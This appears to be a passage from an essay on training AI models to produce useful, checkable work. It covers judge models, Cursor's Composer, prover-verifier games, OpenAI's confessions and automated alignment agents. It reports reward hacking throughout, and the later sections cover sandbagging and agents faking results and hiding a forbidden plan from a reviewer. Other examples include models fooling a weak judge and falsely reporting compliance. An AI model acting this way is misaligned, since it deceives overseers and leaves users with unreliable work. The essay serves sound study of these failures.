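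Some researchers train a model to predict slow outcomes instead of waiting for them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations, which papers collect over years. It trains a judge model to predict from titles and abstracts which of two papers was cited more, then uses the judge's predictions to reward another model for proposing research ideas. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) similarly trains a model on records of real AI experiments to predict how much a proposed experiment would improve results. Predicting the results takes far less compute than running every experiment.

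In both cases the judge is based on real outcomes, but the reward for a new idea is still a prediction that a model makes from a description. The model being trained could therefore learn to write abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers. In the work on experiments, the developers also add some predicted results to the records as if they were real, so the predictor's mistakes could reinforce themselves.

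### What users keep and what they change

Programmers find out sooner whether an assistant's work is useful. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the company behind the code editor in METR's first trial, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses. The company can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparative test on real users, the training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The gains are modest and reported by the company itself, but whether a user keeps an edit reflects its downstream value much more closely than a thumbs-up does.

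Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Such questions are often appropriate, so this behaviour is hard to recognise in any one conversation. Cursor noticed it because the overall rate of editing was falling sharply, and then changed the reward.

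Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat with real users, who are trying to get something done, than on a benchmark. That is true of faults that users notice. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, while many of the repairs to agents' merged code came days or weeks later, so a model that hides an error for an hour would still be rewarded.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) scores a model's draft by how many small pieces of text somebody has to add, delete or replace to turn it into the version they use. Lower scores are better, and a draft left unchanged scores zero.

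Scoring a draft by how little the user edits it suits a person who edits every draft with care. With workslop, it could do the opposite of what the developer wants, because a business plan that the sender forwards unread gets a perfect score. The number of edits is also a poor guide to their importance, since correcting a wrong price may take one digit while adjusting the tone of a sound report may take hundreds of words. Counting the recipient's edits would be much better, but the developer rarely sees those.

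### Making work easier to check

Developers can also reward work for being easy to check. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding correct work is therefore not always enough, because the recipient still has to check that it is correct.

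Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover gets the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when its role is "helpful", or with a wrong one when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so that old tricks stop working.

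Over several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often. But the prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. The loss may well be worth accepting when somebody else has to check the work, because easier checking saves the reviewer time and lets fewer errors through.

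A solution can be clearly laid out, with every step spelled out, and still contain a wrong step. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones looked sound except for one subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later mistakes, although that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

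The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poor settings for these runs could also explain the result. If they are right, having a second copy of a model approve its work is a bad basis for both training and review.

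A bigger obstacle is that the game needs problems with known answers. Without them, the verifier could learn only what looks right, and the prover would be rewarded for producing it. Code comes closest to maths because tests can stand in for the answers. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) gives an extra reward to the best of several programs that all pass their tests. An AI evaluator ranks them after inspecting the code and running its own checks, and it can declare a tie. The trained agents passed more tests and needed fewer steps. This reward targets the faults that made METR's maintainers reject working patches, but an agent could still learn to satisfy the evaluator without meeting maintainers' needs.

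For reports, the nearest equivalent is to link each claim to its source. The law students who reviewed debt cases were faster and more accurate with an assistant that did this. Links also make training easier, because a grader can open the source and check whether it supports the claim. That is a much narrower question than whether the report is good. The business plan's imaginary competitor feature would fail this check.

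But a report can pass the check and still lack substance. The model could link only trivial claims, choose a weak source that agrees with it, or quote a real passage out of context, as the reading model did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The check also can't catch omissions, such as the plan's missing budget, because there is no link for a grader to follow.

### Rewarding honest admissions separately

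Leaving the budget out of a report does less harm if the assistant admits it. In ordinary training, admitting a gap can lower the score, so OpenAI has tried asking for the admission separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, the *confession*, which the model writes after its answer. In it, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

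OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If half of the answers had broken one, the model would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those.

One experiment deliberately used a weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions, in which it reported whether it had failed. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and it fooled the judge more and more often. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

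*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by saying that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. A model may find a programming task too hard and cheat, but it can easily show how it cheated, and that account is easy to check. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

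By the same argument, confessions will fail when a model is rewarded more for keeping quiet. This would happen if the judge missed an invented market figure 98% of the time but accepted an honest admission of it only 90% of the time because it sometimes misunderstood. Such cases are most likely in work that is hard to check. A model could also appear candid by confessing to a clumsy heading while leaving out the invented figure.

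It isn't clear how much of the improvement is greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after the training and found that the trained model more often said plainly that it had failed, where the earlier model had said it was unsure. That is useful to a reader, but the model could have become more thorough rather than more honest. On a test in which models deliberately underperform, the trained model did worse by this measure. It usually admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it gave them to avoid scoring too well to be released.

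Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its own mistake. This limits how much confessions can do about workslop. Greenblatt's agents could identify the parts of the job they had skipped and reported them as soon as he asked, so a routine confession would probably have helped him a lot. But a confession won't reveal the problem when a model mistakes a generic list of "pain points" for a proper user analysis. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

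OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so somebody has to read them and act. The model writes one only on request, in a separate message. The colleague who receives a business plan would benefit only if the plan came with the confession attached and the sender hadn't deleted it. Some models' ordinary reports on their work are a poor substitute. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), two small models broke a rule in about 20 runs and falsely reported that they had complied in 12 of them, though two others never made such false reports.

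### Faults that AI agents can already reduce

Developers can reduce a fault much faster once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten faults in small open models. Several are closely related to workslop, including deception, sycophancy, claims that a given source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

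Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

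and combined these with a geometric mean. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average gives it 40%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

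The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and mostly still worked in longer conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since they could test and revise about 150 methods while each human idea got one attempt.

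In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The early version's score in the audit rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. So the approach isn't restricted to tiny models, although the score covers only the same ten faults.

Chen and colleagues found that their agents tried to fake results in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the benchmarks' format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The trained models could also have faults that none of the benchmarks or audits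 cover.

All of this depended on benchmarks that could show whether a method worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that without them, even agents that aren't sabotaging anything could produce convincing safety research with errors that nobody notices.

Workslop falls between the two cases. Some of its faults, such as invented sources, are already measurable, and agents like these could probably reduce them soon. Scoring whether a plan helps the person who has to carry it out is much harder, and a single benchmark would not be enough. When Chen and colleagues let their agents work towards only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks.
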